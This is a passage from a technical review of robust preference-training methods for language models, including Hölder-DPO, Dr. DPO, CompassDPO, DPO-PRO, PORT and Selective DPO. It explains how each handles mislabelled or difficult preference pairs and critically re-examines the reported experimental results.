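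Changing α between 6 and 30 made little difference, though smaller values worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summaries, perhaps because summaries have more objective answers. Dropping 20 or 30% of pairs worked better than dropping 10%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed ratio can remove too much or too little when nobody knows the true error rate.

### Hölder-DPO and the influence function

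Hölder-DPO estimates that rate from the trained model. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, begin with the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. Suppose flipped pairs replace a small fraction η of a clean dataset, and θ*(η) is the set of parameters that training then produces. The influence function measures how fast those parameters change as the first flipped pairs appear:

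IF = |∂θ*(η)/∂η| at η = 0

For the methods here, it depends on the average gradient of the loss on flipped pairs, computed for the model that clean data would have produced. It therefore depends on how much gradient weight a flipped pair gets when the model already ranks the two responses correctly.

Fujisawa and colleagues call a method redescending if its influence function falls to zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong. DPO is not redescending, because the weight it gives such a pair rises to 1. Conservative and robust DPO only shift that weight by a constant, and IPO's weight has no upper bound, so they fail as well. ROPO would also fail, because its weight has a floor above zero. The paper claims that no existing alignment method is redescending, but its proof covers only five methods. It doesn't cover KTO, whose weight on a single response falls to zero.

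Hölder-DPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the model's probability p for the label approaches zero. With p = σ(m), the new loss is

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ)

where γ is 2 by default. This loss levels off as p approaches zero, so strongly disputed labels have almost no pull. Differentiating it gives a gradient weight of

γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)²

At γ = 2, the weight peaks at a margin of 0 and falls to 0.5% of that peak at −4 and +4. KTO gives a single response 7% of its peak weight at −4, so Hölder-DPO comes much closer to ignoring the pair. The weight in the theorem is p^γ(1 − p), without the square. The practical loss differs because it estimates one term by averaging over the training pairs, which the paper lists as a limitation.

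At the default setting of γ = 2, the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to −1, so Hölder-DPO meets the same symmetry condition as ROPO's sigmoid and tolerates random flips for the same reason. The practical loss lacks this symmetry at any other value of γ.

### Estimating how many labels are bad

If training really ignores flipped labels, the model fits only the remaining fraction 1 − η of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by a scale factor and solve for the value that fits the whole dataset best, which should be close to 1 − η. In terms of the model's probabilities for the recorded labels, the estimate works out as

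η̂ = 1 − mean(p) · mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ))

If the model gives 75 labels a probability of 95% and 25 labels a probability near zero, the formula returns 25%. The method then sorts the pairs by p and marks the lowest 25% as mislabelled. ROPO uses the same order, but here the data determine the cutoff.

The theory assumes that the correct model would give flipped labels a probability p so low that p^γ is close to zero. This is reasonable for the leap-year pair but not for close calls. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, the correct model gives the reversed label a probability of 40%, so p^γ is still 0.16 when γ = 2.

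Any spread in the model's confidence also affects the practical formula's estimate. Suppose every label in a dataset is correct, and the model gives half of them a probability of 95% but can't rank the other half, which get 50%. The formula then estimates that 15% of the labels are bad, although none are. The unranked pairs could be ambiguous, or the model might not have learnt them yet.

Fujisawa and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews with GPT-2-large, in much the same setup that Chowdhury and colleagues used for robust DPO. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every flip rate from 10 to 40%. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of labels flipped, the result depended on γ:

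| γ | Estimated share of bad labels | Marked pairs that had flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% |

At γ = 2, the method found about 55% of the flipped labels. At γ = 6, it found about 86% but also marked more correct labels as flipped. Setting γ to match the true rate of flipped labels would work best, but the method is meant to find that rate.

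On HH_Golden, Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates with two small models and detected flipped labels almost perfectly. Both tests suit the method because their pairs are clear, which makes flipped labels easy to detect. On OpenAssistant with 40% of labels flipped, a 12-billion-parameter model won 64.7% of comparisons after training with Hölder-DPO and 60.2% after training with DPO.

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to real datasets without flipping any labels. It estimated that about 25% of labels in the original HH were bad, the highest share of the three datasets they checked. They note that this agrees with earlier reports, but the agreement is weak support because changing γ can move the estimate by 20 points, as the table shows.

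The researchers read the pairs that the method had marked and found that many had a problem other than a reversed label. Often, both responses supplied the information sought in a harmful request that a model should refuse. As in Yeh and Li's filtering tests, such pairs may be worth removing, but calling them mislabelled overstates how often annotators chose the wrong response.

Removing the marked pairs improved win rates for every training method tested, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. On HH, Hölder-DPO may therefore be most useful as a filter that developers run once before training with a simpler loss.

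### When the model confirms its own errors

Both methods use the model's preferences to identify suspect labels, although the model learnt those preferences from the same labels. Liang and colleagues describe ROPO as refining the model and the data at the same time. If the model has confidently learnt something false, these methods give less weight to the labels that could correct it, and the filter may then delete them.

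Every margin starts at zero, so this danger comes from errors that spread from other pairs during preference training, not directly from the model's earlier preferences. Errors can spread when most of the labels on some type of pair are wrong in the same way.

Suppose annotators like long answers so much that they pick the longer response in 70% of the pairs where the shorter one is better. If the model treats these pairs alike, DPO's ideal solution gives the longer response a 70% preference. ROPO's loss raises that to 95% because it amplifies the majority preference. The correct labels then have margins of about −3, so the filter would drop them first. If pairs of this type make up half the dataset, their correct labels are 15% of it and could all fall within the 20% that the filter drops. The next round of training would then include almost no evidence against the bias.

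The influence function doesn't rule this out, because it describes a model close to the one that clean labels would produce, where wrong labels have little effect. Near a model that has learnt the length bias, correct labels lose their influence for the same mathematical reason.

Neither paper addresses this objection directly, but both partly answer it. Liang and colleagues keep some of DPO's loss, so disputed pairs retain at least a quarter of the maximum weight until the filter drops them. The new responses bring back lost prompts, but the method selects the replacement pair using the model's own loss, so the replacement is unlikely to contradict the model's existing preferences. They also argue that an outside judge would cost more and could itself be wrong in specialised areas. That is a fair point, although an outside judge's errors at least wouldn't come from the same labels. Fujisawa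 and colleagues assume that the correct model assigns very low probability to flipped labels, which leaves open whether training on biased labels ever gets close to that model.

The evidence on systematic errors is thin. The 2024 version of *ROPO* tested only random flips, and Fujisawa and colleagues' artificial errors were all random flips too. Xu and colleagues call it "ungrounded" to assume that errors are independent of the content, and they name *ROPO* among the papers that do so. In the version of *ROPO* published at the ICML conference in 2025, Liang and colleagues report that the method also beat every baseline under "four practical noise settings". But even non-random errors test the objection only if they outnumber the correct labels on some type of pair, because otherwise the model can still learn the right rule from the correct labels.

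The cleaned HH data provide the most realistic test, because real annotators made the errors and GPT-4, which had no part in the filtering, judged the results. The higher win rates suggest that removing the pairs the model flagged helped on average, but they could hide losses on particular kinds of prompt. For the harmful requests, removing a pair also removes the annotator's judgment of which bad answer was less dangerous, and this loss would barely change the overall win rates if such prompts were rare in the test.

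## Dr. DPO and CompassDPO, which limit high-loss pairs within a batch

ROPO discards suspect pairs between rounds of training. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO instead adjust each pair's influence at every update by comparing its loss with the losses of the other pairs in its batch, the small group of pairs used for that update. Neither method needs an estimate of the flip rate or a second model.

### How Dr. DPO weights a batch

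*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes poor responses among the worked examples from reversed labels. Poor responses give DPO a weaker reference model, and a smaller β helped because it let the trained model move further from that reference. Reversed labels were harder to deal with, and on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, lowering β did not bring DPO back to the level it reached with clean labels.

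Dr. DPO therefore adds a second setting, β′. If ℓᵢ is the DPO loss −log σ(mᵢ) of pair i in a batch of N pairs, the new loss is

−β′ log[(1/N) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/β′)]

This is the lowest value that a weighted average of the losses can reach when unequal weights carry a penalty of strength β′. The weights that reach it are proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/β′). A small β′ gives high-loss pairs very little weight, while a very large β′ gives plain DPO. ROPO's filter solves a similar problem with all-or-nothing weights.

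Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model on the worst reweighting of its data within some limit. The worst reweighting would give more weight to high-loss pairs, but Dr. DPO's formula gives more weight to low-loss pairs. It therefore uses the most favourable reweighting, although the paper describes it as the worst case. Giving high-loss pairs less weight can discount wrong labels, but it also discounts correct labels on hard pairs.

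Since exp(−ℓ) is σ(m), a pair's total gradient weight before normalization is σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m). At the default β′ = 1, this becomes σ(m)σ(−m), which has the same shape as KTO's weight on a single response.

| Margin m | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

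The loss then divides these weights by the batch average of σ(m)^(1/β′). If every margin is 0, each pair gets a weight of 0.50, as in DPO. Dr. DPO is also identical to DPO when the batch contains only one pair. In the earlier example with 20% reversed labels, the reversed pairs carry 20% of the total weight under Dr. DPO, compared with 93% under DPO.

Minimising the β′ = 1 loss over a whole dataset maximises the average of σ(m), which is the same as minimising ROPO's sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO therefore tolerates random flips and exaggerates narrow majorities, as ROPO's sigmoid loss does.

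Dr. DPO's default setting downweights high-loss pairs less than the paper's illustration suggests. Wu and colleagues compare a correct pair with a loss of 0.1 to a flipped pair with a loss of 1.0, and show that the flipped pair's batch weight falls almost to zero at β′ = 0.1. At the default of β′ = 1, the flipped pair still gets 2.7 times the gradient weight of the correct one, down from 6.6 times under DPO.

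### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

The main test used Pythia-2.8B, trained on HH with some labels flipped at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model's implicit reward ranks in the same order as the labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
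| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every flip rate tested, though it lost almost as much accuracy as DPO between 0 and 40% flipped labels. GPT-4 also compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% with no flips to 49.0% with 40% flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Reversing labels at random shouldn't improve a model, so that rise suggests the win rates vary a lot for reasons unrelated to label noise.

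The best β′ became smaller as the flip rate rose, so the ideal setting depends on an unknown flip rate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may need a search for the best β′.

### How a few pairs come to dominate

CompassDPO first appeared as winsorized DPO, after a statistical technique that pulls extreme values in to a limit instead of deleting them. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, start from a diagnosis of what goes wrong in DPO. They measure each pair's gradient energy, the squared size of its gradient. Suppose a share η of the pairs in a batch have margins of −m or lower and the rest have margins of at least +m. The ratio of the disputed pairs' total energy to that of the others is then at least

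κ · η/(1 − η) · e^(2m)

where κ allows for one group's margins being more sensitive to the model's parameters than the other's. With η = 0.2 and κ = 1, the disputed fifth has more energy than everything else once m passes 0.69. At m = 4, it has about 745 times as much.

These figures are more extreme than the 93% share of gradient weight because energy squares the weights. Energy also doesn't account for direction, so many small gradients that point the same way can move a model further than their summed energy suggests.

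When the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO for three epochs, the energy first spread out across the batch and then concentrated, until fewer than 30% of pairs accounted for more than half of it. This concentration is only moderate, since the highest-energy 30% of pairs in any uneven batch will account for well over 30% of the energy. The researchers trained the comparison run with their own method for one epoch, so the two curves cover different amounts of training.

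### Mixing in the reversed loss

CompassDPO treats the most strongly disputed pairs as possible reversals. It replaces their DPO loss L(m) with the mixture (1 − w)L(m) + wL(−m), which is conservative DPO's loss with a separate w for each pair. The average w in a batch can't exceed a budget, which is 15% in the listed settings. The allocation rule is sparse. When a batch contains a strongly disputed pair, only pairs whose margins are within 1 of the most negative margin in the batch can have a nonzero w.

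The mixture's gradient weight is σ(−m) − w. At a margin of m = −4, setting w = 0.5 reduces the weight from 0.98 to 0.48, and w = 1 reduces it to −0.02. Even a full reversal (w = 1) does little more than remove the pair's influence on the gradient, because the model already ranks the pair in the reversed order.

Mixing starts only after the first 30% of training because margins are not very informative before then, and without this warm-up the method could do worse than plain DPO. In a later check on Llama-3.2-3B, a separate reward model disagreed with the label on 1,328 (90%) of the 1,469 training examples that received some mixing. This is a good sign that the margins pick out doubtful labels, although the reward model may make some of the same mistakes as the language model.

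### The soft cap, worked through on five pairs

The second step limits the highest losses in the batch, and it runs from the start of training. It sets a threshold τ at the 70th percentile of the losses and measures how far each higher loss exceeds it. It then pulls those losses towards τ:

capped loss = (1 − λᵢ)ℓᵢ + λᵢτ

Each λᵢ is the pair's share of the total excess, multiplied by N and by a strength ρ_w, and λᵢ is capped at 1. The strength ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 and rises when more of the batch has negative margins.

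Suppose five pairs have margins of +4, +2, 0, −3 and −4 during the warm-up, when there is no mixing. Interpolating between the third and fourth losses puts τ at 2.58. The strength formula gives ρ_w = 0.27, so the pairs above τ share a total of about 1.34.

| Margin | Loss | Share of excess | λ | Capped loss | DPO weight | Weight after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
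| +2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 25% | 0.33 | 2.89 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 75% | 1 | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0 |

For the last column, the gradient is computed with τ and λ held constant. The pair at −3 keeps two-thirds of its weight, whereas a filter would keep all of it or none. The pair at −4 keeps none, because its capped loss no longer depends on how the model ranks the two responses. For that update, the cap has the same effect as discarding the pair.

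A down-weighted pair stays in the dataset and may regain some weight in the next epoch, either because it lands in a batch with worse pairs or because the model has learnt enough from other examples to lower the pair's loss. A pair that ROPO drops can return only at the next round of filtering.

The cap also depends only on relative losses. If all five margins were 100 times smaller, as they might be near the start of training, the last pair would have a margin of −0.04. The model would barely favour either response, yet λ would still be 0.97. KTO and Dr. DPO would leave such a pair at almost full weight. CompassDPO can therefore limit a hard but correct example, such as the shirt-price pair, before the model has learnt anything that counts against its label.

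### Results on safety data

Liu and colleagues trained four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 27,000 training pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each model's response was safer than the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2 | 44.9 | 42.8 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 44.2 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3 | 72.9 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
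| Robust DPO | 46.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

CompassDPO ranked first on all four models, but Dr. DPO achieved most of the same gain over DPO. On Llama-3-8B, one automated judge found 26.6% of DPO's responses to harmful prompts unsafe, compared with 4.4% for Dr. DPO and 4.5% for CompassDPO. Averaged over four outside safety tests and two judges, CompassDPO had the lowest rate of unsafe responses on every model, with the largest lead over Dr. DPO on Pythia-2.8B (7.7% against 11.4%).

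In the ablations, also on Pythia-2.8B, the cap alone helped more than the mixing alone, and the two together worked best. Mixing budgets from 5 to 40% gave similar results. Larger budgets hurt performance, which Liu and colleagues say is because the mixing reached pairs that were merely hard or nearly tied. They also say that an overly strong cap suppresses "useful gradients from genuinely informative hard pairs".

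They then flipped labels at random and trained Pythia-2.8B again:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.2 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| 10% | 45.1 | 56.6 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 43.2 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| 30% | 41.8 | 52.9 | 55.1 |

Flipping 30% of labels lowered DPO's score by only 2.4 points, compared with 4.8 for CompassDPO, although the paper describes a rapid collapse for DPO. But DPO had gained little over the untrained model, and the flipped labels removed about 60% of that gain, compared with about a quarter for Dr. DPO and CompassDPO. CompassDPO has a clearer advantage on harmful prompts, where its rate of unsafe responses, measured by the same automated judge, rose from 13.0% to 22.1%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 17.0% to 32.0%.

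CompassDPO also outperformed DPO when the researchers concentrated the flipped pairs in the warm-up period, before mixing took effect, although this reduced performance more than spreading them out.

### Noise resistance or stronger updates?

Both methods beat DPO even when no labels have been flipped. Wu and colleagues infer that HH must already contain wrong labels. It probably does, but the gains alone don't show that the methods work by resisting those labels. CompassDPO's lead over DPO on Pythia-2.8B was 15.7 points with the original labels and 13.3 points with 30% flipped. If resistance to wrong labels were the main benefit, the lead should have grown.

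The methods may instead train the model harder in the direction that most labels favour. The Llama-3-8B results fit this explanation. Neither conservative nor robust DPO singles out disputed pairs, but robust DPO, which raises every weight equally, scored 12.9 points above DPO and almost matched Dr. DPO. Conservative DPO scored 9.7 points below DPO, and it lowers every weight equally.

Safety tests favor this kind of push, because a model that refused every request would rarely give an unsafe answer and would often look safer than the dataset's response. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on HH's helpfulness labels instead, CompassDPO led DPO by 3.2 points (81.3% against 78.1%), compared with 11.8 points for the same model on safety data. CompassDPO also scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench (3.37 against 3.28), but both scored below the untrained model's 3.69.

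Stronger updates don't fully explain the gains, however. On Pythia-2.8B, robust DPO gained 2.3 points over DPO, while Dr. DPO gained 13.2. In the HH test with 40% of labels flipped, the Dr. DPO model stayed slightly closer to the reference model than the DPO model did, with a KL divergence of 7.96 versus 8.32.

The two explanations are also hard to separate in principle. In the example with 20% reversed labels, DPO lowers a true margin of 4, whereas Dr. DPO keeps raising it because it gives less weight to the reversed pairs. The safety experiments used one β and one learning rate for all methods. Tuning both for each method and comparing models at the same distance from the reference model would be a fairer test.

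### DPO-PRO and the price of robustness

If a method discounts useful labels, the cost should show up when the labels are clean. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with a method called DPO-PRO, which really does prepare for the worst case. It needs a soft label q, the estimated probability that people prefer the first response, taken from repeated votes, a language-model judge or a reward model. An imaginary adversary may move q to any p that satisfies

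(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q)

and always moves it against the model's current ranking. The result is the DPO loss plus a charge proportional to the size of the margin. The charge is largest for pairs near 50% and vanishes at 0 and 100%. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, q is always 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO unless the developer softens the labels first.

DPO-PRO does not reduce the weight of pairs where the model's preference strongly contradicts the label. With ρ = 0.1, a pair with q = 0.9 and a margin of −4 has a gradient weight of 0.98, compared with 0.88 for DPO on the same soft label. DPO-PRO instead protects against noisy labels by limiting confidence. At this ρ, a 90% preference becomes a target of about 81%, and any preference between 35 and 65% becomes a tie.

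The researchers trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, with soft labels from a reward model. At noise level α, they replaced each soft label q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q). For a second task, they used Llama-3-8B to write scoring rules that decide which mothers should receive calls from a health programme. All figures are win rates against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Test | Noise α | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
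|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, reward model | 0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| | 0.3 | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| | 0.6 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| | 0.3 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 35.2 | 33.5 |
| | 0.6 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Health programme, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | not tested | 35.3 |
| | 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | not tested | 63.9 |

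Kim and colleagues state that plain DPO beats the robust methods on the health task when there is no noise, and their table shows a wide margin. On UltraFeedback, the ranking depends on the judge. DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.008 scored highest with the reward model, while Dr. DPO scored highest with GPT-4o-mini, followed by DPO. Kim and colleagues also claim that DPO-PRO leads on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but both DPO and Dr. DPO did better at α = 0.3.

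DPO-PRO wins at α = 0.6 by not learning from labels that favor the worse response, so the result is less impressive than it looks. At that noise level, more than half of the preference is reversed, and even a pair with an obvious winner gets a soft label of 40% for the better response. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats every such pair as a tie, and its ideal solution is to leave the reference model unchanged.

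On UltraFeedback, the stronger setting lowers performance on clean labels by about 3 points with either judge. The apparent drop on the health task is nearly 20 points, but that figure is unreliable because both robust methods improved there when the researchers corrupted the labels, DPO-PRO by 28.6 points. Dr. DPO was also at a disadvantage in these experiments if its batch average covered only the reported batch size of two, since each pair then had just one other to compare with.

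### PORT, which reweights tokens

All of these methods give one weight to a whole pair, even though a bad response may be wrong in only a few words. Zhu and colleagues use the example of a response that names Sydney as Australia's capital because it is the largest city. Most of its tokens are harmless. Their method, PORT, ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch and compares the two responses position by position. If F_w and F_l are the percentile ranks of the winner's and loser's tokens at position t, the weight on that position's contribution to the margin is

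1.5 · exp(−0.3(F_l − F_w))

A position counts for less when the model finds the rejected token much more likely than the preferred one. This is based on a theoretical result that weights should fall as the flip probability and the size of the token's gradient increase. The rank gap is a rough substitute that has a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it stands for. Two responses also rarely line up word for word, so the tenth token of one may be unrelated to the tenth token of the other.

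With these settings, the weights run from about 1.1 to 2.0. PORT therefore gives every token more than DPO's weight of 1, which enlarges every contribution to the margin, much as a larger β would. Some of its advantage could come from that change of scale. PORT also has the usual problem with hard-but-correct pairs. If the model expects "£96" where the correct answer says "£100", the position that matters most gets one of the smallest weights.

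With 30% of labels flipped in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions, Llama-2-7B's win rates as judged by GPT were 56.8% with DPO, 61.6% with Dr. DPO and 67.6% with PORT. Qwen3-4B's were 46.3%, 52.5% and 53.6%, respectively. PORT's lead over Dr. DPO was smaller on Qwen3-4B, at about the size of the variation between training runs.

On HH with 40% noise, PORT produced safe responses 53% of the time when flips were uniform and 49% when they fell mainly on close pairs. The corresponding rates for Dr. DPO were 48% and 44%. The paper also reports GPT win rates for HH, but they add little independent evidence because they follow the safety rates almost exactly. A single linear function of the safety rate predicts all but one win rate to within 0.2 points, which is closer than two separate judges would normally agree.

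## Selective DPO and the value of hard examples

Methods that discount disputed pairs also lose some correct labels, which researchers usually treat as a drawback. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss can be a benefit. (A different Gao led the 2024 noise experiment.) They claim that some pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that training on them makes the model worse even when the labels are correct. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the hardest part of the dataset, usually half, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

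### Measuring difficulty

The first measure, the learned step, is the point in the model's training after which a pair's margin stays above 0.4. The researchers hold the pair out of training and check its margin as the model learns from other pairs. The threshold is low, since a margin of 0.4 means the model gives the label a probability of 60%. Harder pairs have later learned steps.

The Selective DPO study tracked 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs over 40 training runs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten subsets of the data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, so a pair's difficulty doesn't depend on a single run. But a pair with a reversed label would be just as consistently difficult, because if most labels are right, every model learns a rule that contradicts the reversed label.

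Checking margins throughout training is expensive, so Selective DPO uses validation loss instead:

1. Split the dataset into two random halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss of the pairs it has not seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

For each of the four models, this average correlated with the average learned step at 0.92 to 0.93. The procedure trains six models on half the data each, then does a final run on the easier half, so it needs about 3.5 times as much training as plain DPO.

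Selective DPO ranks pairs by validation loss, which is nearly the same as ranking them by margin, as ROPO's filter does. However, ROPO scores pairs that its model has trained on and may have memorised, while Selective DPO scores only unseen pairs. Selective DPO also discards far more pairs, about half the dataset. In the FA-DPO experiments, a small model trained with DPO ranked 68% of UltraFeedback test pairs as labelled. At that accuracy, the discarded half would contain all the pairs that the model ranks against their labels (32% of the dataset) and another 18% that it ranks as labelled, but by a small margin.

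A pair that the scoring models rate −4 therefore gets a weight of zero, as would most pairs rated near 0. A pair rated +4 stays in the dataset and gets DPO's usual weight, which starts at 0.50.

### Training on the easier half

Gao, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller, cleaner Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They compared three ways of presenting the data: all pairs in random order, all pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla) in random order. The reward model ArmoRM then compared the models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

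Including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate for all four models on both datasets, by 9.4 points overall on UltraFeedback. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. The researchers tuned the learning rate for random-order DPO and reused it for the other two settings, so any bias should favour random-order DPO.

They then ran the standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo judging AlpacaEval 2. These are the win rates after training on UltraFeedback, with the length-adjusted figures in brackets:

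| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2 (8.4) | 4.6 (6.2) |
| DPO | 12.5 (15.1) | 15.5 (18.2) |
| DPO with label flipping | 13.1 (15.4) | 15.9 (19.1) |
| DPO with label smoothing | 12.7 (15.2) | 14.8 (17.7) |
| KTO | 9.1 (13.1) | 12.4 (14.2) |
| WPO | 23.7 (24.4) | 22.2 (23.1) |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 (27.1) | 25.3 (24.9) |

The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16% over DPO is in percentage points of raw win rate. Adjusted for length, the gains are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. WPO, a DPO variant that gives more weight to responses the model would be likely to write, scores much closer to Selective DPO than DPO does. The researchers chose the 50% cut-off for UltraFeedback from earlier experiments on the same 805 prompts used for the final scores, so those scores may be slightly inflated. On Arena-Hard, a separate set of 500 challenging prompts,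 Selective DPO still led DPO by 6.6 and 8.2 points.

Label flipping reversed the labels that ArmoRM judged to be wrong. Label smoothing used conservative DPO with an assumed error rate of 40%. Neither changed the scores by more than a point. That rate is drastic because it gives every pair a target margin of only 0.41, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from milder smoothing.

### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

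If the hardest pairs are hard because their labels are wrong, reversing those labels should turn harmful data into useful data. Gao, Li and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on the Argilla dataset. They sorted the pairs from easy to hard and flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. The win rate still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the main cause of the drop.

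The test is weaker than it looks, because flipping a group of labels corrects more than it spoils only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose 11 in every 100 labels are wrong, the rate suggested by the MT-Bench figures, and all 11 are among the hardest 40. Flipping those 40 corrects 11 labels and spoils 29. The hard pairs would then do more damage than before, even if the 11 wrong labels had caused all the original damage. So the test suggests that most of the hardest 40% had correct labels, but it can't show whether the wrong minority caused the harm.

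Flipping only the labels that ArmoRM rejected is a better test, and it raised scores by no more than 0.9 points. But Yeh and Li found in their cleaning experiments that reversing disputed labels could do harm even where removing the same pairs helped. A more informative test would remove the pairs whose labels an independent judge rejects and keep the other hard pairs.

The paper's examples suggest that difficult pairs are a mixture of demanding tasks with correct labels and pairs with wrong labels. In the three easiest Argilla pairs, a clear answer beats a childish one full of giggling and bouncing. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline, the three examples have correct labels but need more skill. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. Of the three most difficult pairs,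 the researchers consider two mislabeled. In one of these two, a gushing response about World Cup tickets beats the correct answer, "Yes". A model that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid this style will strongly, and correctly, contradict that label.

Nine examples are too few to establish proportions, but they fit the idea that performance starts to fall on hard but correct pairs and that mislabelled pairs are concentrated further along. The researchers also tested two other explanations by mixing random pairs into every batch, to test whether the model was forgetting easy ones, and by raising and lowering the learning rate. Neither change prevented the decline.

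### Larger models can use more of the data

If hard pairs do harm because they exceed the model's ability, a more capable model should be able to use more of them. Gao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard, with ten runs for each size. They fitted a parabola to the win rates and found its peak.

| Model size | Share of data at the peak |
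|---|---|
| 3B | 64% |
| 7B | 71% |
| 14B | 81% |

This is the best evidence that difficulty depends on the model, since the same labels helped one model and harmed another. However, it comes from one model family and one small dataset. The share of data used is also tied to the number of updates, because a model that stops at 64% trains for less time. Larger models may also rank pairs more accurately, so that more of the wrong labels fall at the very end. That would move the peak even if model size had no effect on how well models learn from hard pairs.

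The three points imply that the best share of data to train on rises by about 8 percentage points each time the model doubles in size. If that continued, a model of roughly 70 billion parameters would do best with all the data. But a larger model can't make a wrong label useful, so on a dataset where 11% of labels are wrong, the best share might level off near 89%. No one appears to have published this test on models above 14B.

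A larger model can learn more of the hard but correctly labelled pairs, so methods that ignore hard pairs waste more useful data. But once the model has learned those pairs, their margins are no longer negative, and a larger proportion of the pairs still at a margin of −4 will be mislabelled. A fixed cut-off, such as 50%, therefore needs retuning for each model. A weight that depends on the current margin, as in KTO or Dr. DPO, partly adjusts by itself, provided the model can learn the hard pairs from related examples before their weight falls too low.

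When 3B models ranked the data for a 7B model, the ranking helped, but less than the 7B model's own ranking did.

### The case for training on hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They score each pair with a Llama-3-8B model that has already had preference training, sort the pairs by margin, and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. They then use those pairs to train a different model with DPO. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model:

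| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

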